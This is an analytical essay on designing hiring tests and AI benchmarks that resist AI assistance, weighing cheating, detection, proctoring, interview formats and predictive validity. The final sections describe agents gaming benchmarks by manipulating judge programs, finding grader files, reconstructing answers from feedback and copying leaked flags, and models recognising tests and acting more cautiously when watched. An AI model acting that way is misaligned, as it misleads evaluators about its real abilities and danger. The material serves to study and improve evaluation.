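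An unenforced ban can be worse than no ban. Suppose 1,000 people do a take-home, an AI model would score at the 99th percentile, and 200 candidates secretly use it. About ten people can beat the model by themselves, and about two of those ten will have used it anyway. The other 198 cheaters tie at the model's score, ahead of the remaining honest candidates. If the employer interviews the top 50, it will see the ten who beat the model and 40 of the tied cheaters, so about 42 of the 50 will have cheated. If everyone had been free to use AI, those 40 would at least have been drawn at random from everyone who couldn't beat the model.

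### Detection and false accusations

Many employers believe that candidates are breaking the rules. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports on a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British association with 290 employer members. In 2026, 92% of the employers who responded had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. Two-thirds reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, and 47% reported candidates using it in online assessments.

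These figures count employers, so they don't show how many candidates cheat. If every employer interviewed 100 graduates and only about 1% of graduates misused AI, roughly two-thirds of employers would still see at least one case. The 92% also includes unconfirmed suspicions, as does a survey of 63 interviewers by interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, 81% of the interviewers at large technology firms had suspected candidates of cheating.

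Interviewers have little evidence to rely on when they try to identify a particular cheat. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, listens for a delay before the answer, filler such as "That's a good question", and oddly formal language. His agency usually ends the interview when it thinks it has caught someone. But people also pause and speak formally without AI, as Tech Times UK points out. A nervous candidate, or one who learned English from textbooks, could do both.

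If cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate interviewer will be wrong about many of the people they suspect. Suppose an interviewer suspects 70% of the candidates who secretly use AI and 5% of those who don't (these rates are made up). If 100 out of 1,000 candidates use AI, the interviewer suspects 70 of them and 45 honest people, so 39% of those suspected are innocent. If only 20 use AI, the interviewer suspects 14 of them and 49 honest people, so 78% are innocent.

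The same arithmetic applies to software that estimates whether AI wrote something. In its instructor guide, *AI-Resistant Teaching*, Caltech calls such tools unreliable and suggests redesigning the assignment. Short programs are especially hard to judge because there are few sensible ways to write a loop, so two honest candidates may well write the same one.

An employer may find it easier to see that a test has failed than to prove who cheated. Warp, an American startup that automates payroll and benefits, noticed that submissions to its take-home test had begun to look identical. The delegation model predicts this result when most candidates submit the same AI model's answer. Warp concluded that everyone was cheating and dropped the test, VnExpress reported in *Startup bỏ kiểm tra tuyển dụng tại nhà* (2026), drawing on an interview in Business Insider.

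### Supervised rooms and computers

Warp moved to live exercises and interviews. Candidates now get 75 minutes for an open-ended problem and must use AI. The final round is in person, so candidates can't read answers off a screen as they might on a video call. Travel adds about $1,500 to $2,000 per interview for candidates from outside New York. Gabriella Garcia, who runs operations and hiring at Warp, thinks the expense is worth it because many more candidates accept their offers.

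Supervised testing seems to be spreading. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October survey of 1,500 employers by ZipRecruiter, a job site that sells services to employers. In the information sector, 62.5% of employers required a formal skills test at the start of the application process. TechSpot adds that "around 70 percent" have moved such tests to proctored or in-person sessions, but it is unclear whether this means 70% of all employers in the sector or only of those that test. If it means only those that test, about 44% of the sector's employers have made the change.

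*Proctoring* means supervising a test, either in a room or remotely through the candidate's webcam, microphone and screen. BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* cites an industry report in which scores rose more than four times as much in unproctored tests as in proctored ones. BriefGlance takes this as evidence that supervision deters cheats. It may well do so, but employers who pay for proctoring may also set different tests or attract different candidates. Isolating the effect of supervision would require randomly assigning similar candidates to proctored and unproctored tests.

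A laptop's camera doesn't show a phone beside the keyboard, so a remote proctor can miss a second device. A room with the employer's own computer is much safer. Dein.fr recommends bringing candidates on site for this reason, and because it makes questions a little harder to leak. The essay's model is the French school exam, in which everyone answers new questions at the same time, usually without even a calculator. An employer who interviews people one by one can't practically write new questions for each candidate. Once a question leaks, candidates can have AI coach them on it beforehand, which supervision during the interview can't prevent.

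Live tests also take up a lot of staff time. If 300 people apply and each does a 75-minute exercise with an interviewer, the interviewers spend 375 hours. Most employers will therefore supervise only the later rounds, after a résumé or an online test has already eliminated most applicants. If AI has made that first filter unreliable, supervising the finalists won't bring back the good candidates who were already rejected.

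Supervision can also disadvantage people for reasons that have little to do with the job. A rule against external apps, read literally, would exclude the screen reader that a blind programmer needs. In Lovett's terms, the screen reader makes up for a missing access skill without affecting the target skill, so the employer should permit it. Anthropic asks candidates who need accommodations to tell their recruiter early. Nerves are harder to accommodate. Some people program well alone but badly with a stranger watching, so a live test will understate their ability. Hume originally chose a take-home test partly to spare candidates from being watched.

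### Asking for an explanation

An evaluator can let people work unsupervised and then question them about the result. Suppose a candidate submits the program from the earlier digit-sum example, which keeps seven running totals to count numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 7. The evaluator asks what would change for multiples of 11. A candidate who understands the program can answer at once that it needs eleven totals, one for each possible remainder, while one who copied the program from an AI may not know what the totals are for.

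Such questions can expose people who submit perfect-looking work they don't understand. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an interviewer describes a candidate who, when asked, admitted that he had no idea what the first line of his correct solution did. The employer had allowed any AI assistance, but about 20% of the people interviewed could not explain how their solutions worked. That percentage is only a rough indication, because the article doesn't say how many people were interviewed and comes from a newsletter written with a company that sells programming courses.

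Sonar, a company that makes software for checking code, has a policy that lets applicants use AI on take-homes, but they must be able to explain the logic and trade-offs and debug the program if asked. They must also disclose AI use if an interviewer asks. This is fairer than guessing from pauses whether someone used AI, because a suspected candidate can clear up the suspicion by answering.

A candidate's explanation is evidence that they understand the work, but they may still be unable to produce it themselves. They could spend an evening having an AI model explain every line, and would deserve some credit for learning it. Changing the requirements during the interview is a better test, because the candidate can't rehearse for every change. Dein.fr suggests doing this after every take-home. Changing the requirements works less well over video, where an AI model can listen to the question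 and display an answer.

### Coursework

Universities can do this follow-up as an oral examination, in which a student who has handed in a program explains it to an examiner and modifies it. With 200 students and 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, and adding a second examiner for consistency would double the staff time. Questioning a random fifth of the class takes about 13 hours and may deter the rest, as long as students know that anyone could be questioned and that a poor explanation will lower their mark. However, the marks of the other four-fifths remain unchecked.

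A university could instead tell students which uses of AI it allows. A rule such as "you may use AI for ideas but not for code" leaves the assignment as easy to delegate to AI as before, and the instructor usually can't tell whether students follow it. Caltech advises instructors to assume that students could use AI on any assessment, and to change the assessments themselves.

One suggestion is to divide an assignment into stages that build on one another. A student who submits an AI model's plan in the second week then has to develop, defend and correct it in later weeks. Stages alone don't help much if the student has the model do every stage, but they work better when some take place in class.

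Caltech also recommends asking about work that only the student has done. Its example concerns version control, software that records every change to a program. Students have to link to one change they made during their project and explain why they made it and how the software helped them fix a problem, instead of describing the benefits of version control in general. This was a sensible precaution when students mostly pasted questions into chatbots, because a chatbot that has never seen the project can't answer the question. But a coding agent that works inside the project can read its whole history and write a convincing account of any change, and it may have made the change itself.

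How far a student can get through a course by delegating work to AI depends on how the university weights the marks. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of a course, an AI model gets 90% on it, and the pass mark is 50%. The student has 54% and passes without answering any exam questions. If coursework counts for 40%, the student has 36% and needs 14 of the 60 points in the supervised exam, or about 23%. The university can prevent students from passing this way, without changing the coursework, by requiring them to pass the exam separately.

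Homework may still be worth setting even if its marks mean little. Caltech cites research in which students who reported copying their homework did worse in exams than those who reported doing it themselves. Students who copy may be weaker to begin with, so this doesn't prove that copying harmed them, but it would be surprising if practice didn't help.

### Interviews that require AI

The design-software company Canva used to keep AI out of its coding interviews but now requires it. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that AI tools answered the company's computer science questions correctly within seconds, and that some candidates were already using them secretly. In 2025 Canva replaced those questions for frontend and backend engineers with larger, vaguer problems. Instead of programming Conway's Game of Life, a standard exercise with fixed rules,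 a candidate might have to build a system that manages take-offs and landings at a busy airport.

The airport question leaves out most of what a programmer would need to know, such as how many runways there are and what should happen when a plane that is low on fuel arrives during another plane's take-off. A good candidate asks about these details or states their assumptions. A candidate who pastes the question into an AI model gets a program based on assumptions they may not notice.

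*AI Interview Success* (Hörnlund, 2025) describes what Canva's interviewers grade. They look at how candidates break down an unclear problem and decide what to leave out, whether they understand the code well enough to defend it and find its faults, and whether they give the AI suitable jobs and check the results. Candidates do badly if they show off clever prompts, rush to add features, or let the AI do everything. When the interviewer asks a question, candidates should give their own opinion before consulting the AI. This last rule is important because the interviewer could otherwise end up assessing the AI's answers instead of the candidate's.

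Meta controls the AI more tightly. According to Northeastern University's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), Meta began replacing one of its two on-site coding rounds with an AI-assisted one in October 2025 and kept the other without AI. In the new round, candidates have 60 minutes to work on a program spread over several files. They can question an AI assistant in a chat panel, but it can't edit the files. According to an unofficial guide, *Meta's AI round*, interviewers grade problem solving, code quality, testing, and how candidates explain their decisions. The guide warns that the assistant will seem slower and less capable than the tools candidates may have practised with.

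With both rounds, Meta can see how people perform with and without AI, which is useful if the two abilities differ, as Riedl and Weidmann's experiment suggests. Meta also supplies the assistant, so nobody gains from paying for a better one, whereas Canva's candidates bring their own tools. METR's pilot suggests that on a timed test, the choice of tool could matter more than many real differences in skill.

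A shared assistant doesn't remove luck, though. Hello Interview, which sells interview preparation, has collected accounts from Meta's candidates. One candidate finished all three phases in 40 minutes, while Claude Sonnet repeatedly gave a very senior engineer false answers about a maze. It's fair to test how candidates cope with a model's mistakes, but the test is easier for those whose model happens to make fewer.

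### Whether these interviews predict job performance

Newton writes that Canva's new interviews provide "strong predictive signals" about candidates' performance but gives no figures. Canva was still calling the format a pilot, so few people hired through it could have been in their jobs for long. Hello Interview quotes Meta as saying it adopted its own version because the format resembles the working environment and makes cheating with AI less effective. Neither reason is evidence that the highest scorers do the best work once hired. CoderPad's *AI in the Interview Is Not Cheating* praises the format for showing how candidates think, but CoderPad sells the platform Meta uses to run it.

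Newton also reports that candidates with little AI experience often struggled, and says that they could code but lacked the judgement to direct the tools. Canva takes this as a reason to test that judgement. If dein.fr is right that people acquire it quickly, Canva is turning away good engineers who needed a few weeks of practice. Canva could check this by training some unsuccessful candidates and interviewing them again. It currently tells candidates in advance that they will need AI and recommends that they practise, which favours those with the time and money to do so.

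The formats may already need revising. Newton said in 2025 that the new problems couldn't be solved with a single prompt. Agents now finish far longer tasks, so a working airport program no longer shows much about the candidate, and the interviewer is left with an impression of how the candidate worked. Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, acknowledges in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that its interviews don't yet explicitly measure all the skills that now matter, such as product sense and the ability to judge what agents produce.

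The reliability of those impressions depends partly on whether every candidate gets the same questions and marking scheme. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026), a blog post by the developer Laurie Voss, cites a 2022 analysis by Sackett and colleagues in which the correlation with job performance was 0.42 for such structured interviews and 0.19 for free-flowing ones. At those correlations, if an employer hired the top-scoring tenth of candidates, the average hire would perform better than the average applicant by about 0.74 standard deviations with structured interviews and 0.33 with free-flowing ones. The analysis predates these AI interviews, so it doesn't measure how well they work, but an employer who grades "AI collaboration" by general impression has little reason to expect the higher figure.

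### A simulated customer

Voss proposes a new kind of structured interview for junior engineers. Each candidate gets one AI model that plays a customer and another that helps build software, and has to work out what the customer actually needs. The proposal is based on the view that junior engineers now need to be able to find the real problem behind a request more than they need to be programmers.

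For example, a simulated bakery owner might ask for an app that lists the day's orders. A candidate who starts building immediately will produce a tidy list, but one who first asks how the bakery works now may learn that the orders are already in a spreadsheet, and that cakes go missing because two people edit it at once. The written task doesn't mention this problem, so the candidate can't discover it by pasting the task into an AI model.

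The format's weakness is that the customer is also software, so a candidate could have the building model interview the customer and only pass messages between them. Before using the format, an employer should let an agent take the whole interview alone and see how much of the hidden problem it finds. The employer also needs to specify which facts the customer reveals in answer to which questions, since a model that plays the same part 50 times will reveal more in some conversations than in others. With those precautions, the format could give every candidate much the same customer for less money than hiring a trained actor.

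### Dropping the coding test

Rieseberg dropped coding interviews for his team at Anthropic before he had settled on a replacement. According to TechSpot, he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. The decision covers only his team, so applicants to other Anthropic teams will probably still face a coding test.

He asked other managers for better ideas, and Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents because that tells her more about their coding skills. On that view, watching candidates is still useful, but AI has changed what interviewers should look for. Voss objects to hiring for qualities such as "hunger" and "taste" because nobody can say what they mean, and warns that "hunger" may be a code word for youth.

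A more basic problem with portfolios is that a prototype built at home is a take-home test with no time limit, supervision or common task. Rieseberg advises junior engineers to build an ambitious prototype over a weekend, which they can do because AI has made building easier. He would presumably say he is judging the choice of what to build, not the code, but a candidate can also ask an AI model for ideas, and the manager sees only the one the candidate chose to show.

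People without a track record have the most to lose if employers stop testing. Anthropic used its original take-home to find several excellent engineers who had little on their résumés. Voss notes that juniors have since fallen from 27% to 9% of the engineers Anthropic hires, and suspects that across the industry the lack of a good interview is a large part of the reason. Employers may also want fewer juniors because AI now does much of the work juniors used to do, and we can't separate the two explanations from the hiring figures alone.

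Some companies have replaced part of the interview with real work. Shopify has expanded its internship programme from about 100 people a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. According to Dein.fr, the software company Linear pays candidates to work with it for a week. Unlike an hour-long interview, a trial like this lets an employer see how someone handles colleagues, unclear requests and an AI model's mistakes over several days. It is also slow and expensive, and people who already have a job may not be able to take a week off. Voss adds that startups rarely have the resources to supervise interns for six months, and that companies with large programmes still need a way to choose who gets a place.

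## Why resistance and realism conflict

A paid week of work, like the one at Linear, is about as realistic as a hiring test can be. It also resists AI fairly well, because a candidate who talks to colleagues every day can't easily pass off a model's work as their own understanding. But no employer can give 300 applicants a paid week each. Cheaper tests have to leave out some realism, and how well they resist AI depends partly on what they leave out.

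### Three kinds of realism

A test has *task realism* if its problems resemble those of the job. It has *realistic conditions* if test takers get the tools, time and web access they would have at work. People who evaluate AI models also care about *concealment*, which means the test taker can't tell the test from ordinary use.

Few tests have all three. An interviewer who prints out a real bug from the company's software and asks a candidate to find it on paper sets a realistic task under unrealistic conditions. Anthropic's third take-home is closer to the reverse, because candidates work in their own editor with AI but solve puzzles that don't come up at work. A company whose staff pose as customers of its own support chatbot can have all three, since the chatbot has its usual tools and receives ordinary requests.

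Job candidates know when they are taking a test, so they try hard. Psychologists therefore distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone can do in a short burst of best effort, from typical performance over months. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the example of a US Army project in the 1980s. Soldiers did jobs such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step, and most of them presumably did their best. A two-hour take-home also measures maximum performance, however closely it resembles the job, so it can't show whether a brilliant engineer will lose interest after two weeks.

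### Does a resistant test have to be unlike the job?

When Hume was replacing the take-home, he wanted a problem far outside Claude's experience, and found that this conflicted with making the test recognisably like the job. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Most real work is familiar, in that many people have done something similar before.
2. AI models are best at familiar work.
3. A resistant test has to use tasks that models do badly.
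4. So a resistant test has to be unlike real work.

Real work is often less original than it seems to the person doing it. For example, the problem in Hume's failed replacement turned out to resemble ones that many engineers had worked on.

However, AI takes over familiar work first, which changes what a realistic test should contain. Suppose an engineer spends 36 hours a week on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar ones. If AI cuts the familiar tasks to four hours, the unfamiliar ones rise from 10% of working time to 50%. A test made up entirely of unfamiliar problems, once a poor sample of the job, would then represent half of it.

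Hume says the third take-home works because it "simulates novel work". That argument holds only if the puzzles are new in the same way the job is. An engineer who starts on an unfamiliar chip has a manual, colleagues to ask and a large existing program to adapt, while the puzzles use a tiny instruction set and provide no context.

Models' difficulty with obscure programming languages supports the claim that they are best at familiar work, although coding agents soon overcame it by writing their own tools. Models still fail at some work that is familiar to the people who do it. In the earlier examples from Epoch AI and METR, people had to judge the results, so a more accurate claim is that models are best at work that is both familiar and easy to check. Designers can therefore still use realistic tasks that are hard to check.

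A test can resist AI assistance without using tasks that models do badly. In a supervised room without AI, even an easy coding question can separate candidates, though the conditions are unrealistic. A test that allows AI can use tasks that models do fairly well, as long as people can improve on the result. If a model scores 70% alone and candidates who use it score anywhere from 70% to 95%, the employer may still learn a good deal about them.

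Resisting AI assistance doesn't always require an unrealistic task. An employer can keep the task realistic by giving up realistic conditions, or keep both by paying people to judge work that a program can't mark. The conflict is sharpest when the test also has to be cheap, as it does when 1,000 applicants take it at home.

### Realistic work that is slow to test

Hard debugging is part of the work that Hume says is left for performance engineers, but it is difficult to turn into a realistic test that resists AI. The take-home's first star hire worked around a compiler bug in which calculating positions in large tables produced numbers too big for 32 bits. An employer could plant a similar bug in a test, but candidates would need to know the compiler and the program well enough to tell a strange result from a normal one, and a new employee might take weeks to learn that much. A system small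 enough for a candidate to understand in an hour is one an AI model can read in a minute.

A program can't check whether a system design is sensible, and two experienced engineers may disagree about it, so the employer needs a detailed marking guide and probably two markers.

One long task also tends to give a less reliable score than several short ones that take the same time. Suppose that candidates' scores on any two one-hour tasks have a correlation of $r$. The reliability of a test with $k$ such tasks is its correlation with another test of $k$ similar tasks, which is

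$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.3, eight tasks have a reliability of 0.77. A single eight-hour debugging problem might have a reliability of only 0.4, because much depends on whether the candidate happens to suspect the right part of the program early. A test's correlation with job performance can't be higher than the square root of its reliability, so the limit is 0.88 for the eight short tasks and 0.63 for the long one. The 0.3 and 0.4 are made up, but any employer who replaces many small problems with one big one risks lowering this limit.

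Even short tasks add up to a long test if the employer wants a precise result. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) had 65 professional developers solve 19 Java problems over two days to build a measure of programming skill. Few applicants would spend two days applying for one job, particularly if other employers ask for only an hour.

Models are also improving at realistic work, and AI developers have strong reasons to speed this up, because a model that can debug a large system is worth far more to them than one good at puzzle games. An employer could spend weeks preparing a realistic debugging exercise and a fair marking guide, only to find that the next model can do the exercise.

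### Can abstract puzzles predict job performance?

A less realistic test may still give an employer useful scores. Psychologists distinguish tests that use a *sample* of the job, such as repairing a real program, from tests that measure a *sign* of ability, such as completing a pattern of shapes. For decades, they have compared how well each kind predicts job performance.

Sackett and colleagues' 2022 analysis, which Voss cites, revised a well-known set of estimates from 1998. Their 2023 article gives both sets. Each estimate in the table is an average correlation with overall job performance. The last column shows how widely the results vary between settings, excluding the top and bottom tenths.

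| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General reasoning test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

On the 2022 estimates, task realism makes little difference to how well hires perform on average. If an employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, the average hire performs 0.58 standard deviations better than the average applicant when chosen by a work sample, and 0.54 better when chosen by a reasoning test. The reasoning test is less dependable, though, because its correlation with job performance varies more between settings.

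Newer evidence is less favourable to abstract tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.22 for reasoning tests. At that correlation, the average hire in the same example would be only 0.39 standard deviations better. One suggested reason is that there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork, so managers now judge employees on more than the quality of their own output.

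Other psychologists think these estimates are much too low. As in the earlier example of Anthropic's 50 hires, correlations shrink when employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores do. Sackett and colleagues argue that this effect is usually small when researchers test existing employees, because the employer chose them by other means, so they make no correction unless they have good evidence of how large it should be.

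Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that existing employees' scores did vary less than those of the working population in the largest set of studies, whatever the reason. They recommend correcting for this and for unreliable performance ratings. Doing so raises the correlation between reasoning test scores and job performance from 0.32 to 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs, and from 0.13 to 0.39 for unskilled jobs. The corrected figures are more than double the observed ones, so they depend heavily on the correction's assumptions, and the data are more than 50 years old. But even before correction, the tests predicted performance better in more complex jobs, which is encouraging for an employer who wants to use puzzles to hire engineers.

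Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, criticise the 2022 ranking for correcting the figures for some methods but not others, which could put the methods in the wrong order. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of the objections have nothing to do with their rule about corrections. While the order is in doubt, a difference of 0.02 between work samples and reasoning tests isn't a good reason to choose one over the other.

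Bobko and colleagues also object that the ranking compares test formats with abilities. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) similarly notes that an interview, a work sample or a questionnaire about a person's past can measure almost any skill. A puzzle could therefore predict job performance well if it requires the same reasoning as the job, and a realistic-looking task could predict it badly if success depends on having used a particular tool before.

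*The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests* (Lievens and Patterson, 2011) compared three increasingly realistic tests on the same 196 applicants for advanced medical training: a knowledge test, a written test of judgement in work situations, and live simulations in front of assessors. All three predicted later job performance. The judgement test predicted some differences in performance that the knowledge test missed, and the simulations predicted some that the judgement test missed. So, at least for doctors, removing realism lost some information about later performance but kept much of it.

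Employers can recover some of this loss by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six methods together had a correlation of 0.61 with performance, and that leaving out the reasoning test reduced it only to 0.56. The other five methods included a structured interview and a questionnaire about applicants' past experience. An employer who gives candidates abstract puzzles can likewise combine them with other methods.

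Abstract tests may also widen racial gaps in scores. In the United States, the average gap between Black and white test takers is 0.79 standard deviations on reasoning tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews, according to Sackett and colleagues. Replacing a realistic programming test with puzzles therefore might not change the gap much, but replacing an interview with puzzles could increase it considerably.

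None of these studies tested Anthropic's puzzles or anything much like them. Landers, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) observe in *Theory-Driven Game-Based Assessment of General Cognitive Ability* that games are increasingly common in hiring. But a designer can't assume that a new game predicts as well as an established reasoning test. The old correlations also come from people who did the tests themselves. If a candidate takes a standard reasoning test at home and an AI model supplies the answers, the employer can't rely on the 50 years of evidence about that test.

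### Live and closed websites

Tests of AI models involve a similar choice. An agent with access to the live web can find leaked answers. Restricting it to a closed copy of a few websites or a fixed document collection prevents this, but the test then no longer measures some of the skill needed to find reliable sources on the real web.

Shao and colleagues describe benchmark design as having become more realistic in five stages, each of which created new shortcuts:

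- An agent can memorise the answers to a fixed set of questions.
- If a program plays a customer or judges the answers, the agent may be able to manipulate it.
- A simulated environment may generate its tasks by a pattern that the agent can work out.
- In a full copy of a software project, the agent may find the grader's files.
- If a live test gives repeated feedback, the agent can use it to reconstruct the answers.

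They conclude that a realistic test can still resist AI assistance, but that the more realistic a test is, the more thoroughly designers need to check its resistance.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) argues that tests of agents that operate websites and desktop programs need different rules for closed and live sites. Evaluators who host a closed site themselves can block outside searches and allow only approved connections. On the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested, so a complete ban makes no sense. Evaluators should instead date the tasks and answers and record the sources each agent uses. A company's internal system can also leak answers, for instance if its search index contains them.

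Dong and colleagues then used two AI judges and two groups of human reviewers to check 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% should not have counted as failures. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, all correctly, and its 50 failures include errors at these rates, its true success rate on the working tasks is about 57%.

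The live web caused some of these errors. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, five of 23 failures came from broken tasks, with causes including search engines that no longer worked and pages that block automated visitors. In one case, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a Google page that required it to prove it was human. It is debatable whether that task was broken, because an agent in ordinary use would meet the same page. The failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability to search, but it is relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on it for restaurant bookings.

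Scoring on closed sites wasn't always more accurate. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, where a program checks the records in a business system. But on WebArena, which uses self-hosted copies of websites, five of 23 failure verdicts were wrong because the scoring program rejected acceptable answers. In one case, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. With so few attempts per benchmark, the true error rate for WebArena's failures could be from about 10% to 42%. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often an agent passed by finding a leaked answer.

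### When evaluators remove the tools

Evaluators can stop leaks by disconnecting the agent from the web, but its score may then understate what people could do with the agent. Dong and colleagues point out that the same model can look competent with one harness (the software around the model) and helpless with another, because the harness determines what information the model can access and what actions it can take. GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck are an extreme example.

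An underestimate is especially harmful when the test is meant to show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can break into more than 30% of a set of practice systems. In a test without web access, it breaks into 20%, so the developer releases it without them. Users then connect it to a search engine and a better harness, and it breaks into 45%. An overestimate would have led the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which costs money and annoys customers but is usually a smaller mistake.

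What counts as a shortcut also depends on what the test measures. Copying a published attack is a shortcut in a test of whether an agent can discover a weakness in a program, but in a test of how much damage it could do, finding and using that attack is part of the danger, since many real systems have known weaknesses that nobody has repaired. Copying the answer to a practice puzzle is a shortcut in both tests, because a real target doesn't come with a published answer. Some of the agent's extra successes in the old security contests came from copied flags, so neither its score with search nor its score without search is a good estimate of what it could do to a new target.

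When evaluators test how dangerous a model is, they should therefore give it the tools a capable attacker would have, block access to the test's answers, and check the transcripts for answers that leaked anyway. They can also run the test without tools to measure what the model contributes on its own, but they shouldn't treat that score as an upper limit on the danger.

Artificial tasks can also reveal to a model that it is taking a test. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, seemed to recognise the ARC format in unlabelled puzzles.

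Realism and resistance don't always conflict. A model that recognises a test of ability may look for the answers, as in the case Anthropic found, and one that recognises a test of danger may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. A more realistic test would be more resistant in both cases, because the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested. But convincing imitations of ordinary work take a lot of effort to build, and a live website that makes the test more convincing can also give the model access to leaked answers.

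### How the main designs compare

Most of the ratings below are judgements, since no single study has compared all these designs. The lifetimes are the least certain, because few have been recorded and models are improving faster now than when Hume introduced the first take-home. "Resistance" means how well a test of people works when candidates use AI, or how well a test of models works when agents use search, code or memorised answers as shortcuts.

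| Design | Resistance | Realism | Cost | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-like take-home, AI allowed | Low once a model matches most candidates | High for task and conditions | Low per candidate | Anthropic's first version lasted a little over a year, its second several months |
| Take-home with unfamiliar puzzles | Moderate until models catch up | Low for the task, fairly high for conditions | Low per candidate, plus regular rechecking | Probably months; ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five |
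| Supervised test without AI | High | Task can be realistic; conditions are not | Staff time, rooms and travel | Years, if questions stay secret and the job still needs the skill |
| Take-home followed by questions in person | High for understanding, lower for who did the work | High | At least 20 minutes of an examiner's time per person | Probably years |
| Interview that requires AI | Depends on how interviewers mark it | High | About an hour of an interviewer's time, plus training | Perhaps a year for a task, longer for the marking scheme |
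| Paid work trial | Fairly high | Very high | A week's pay and supervision | Years, unless AI takes over most of the job |
| Model test on the live web | Low against leaks | High | Low to run, high to check for leaks | Until answers appear online |
| Model test on fixed documents | High against leaks, low against memory | Moderate | Hundreds of hours to build, then low | Until models learn the answers |
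| New questions or live contests for models | High at first | High for search and security | Skilled work for every round | A single contest, or a few months |
| Private mathematics questions with exact answers | Moderate, because models can find numerical shortcuts | Moderate | High to write, very low to mark | FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months |
| Formal proofs of open problems | High against guessing | High for research, lower for the proof format | Up to $300 per attempt in FrontierMath Erdős | Until someone solves them; 17 of 68 had solutions within three months |
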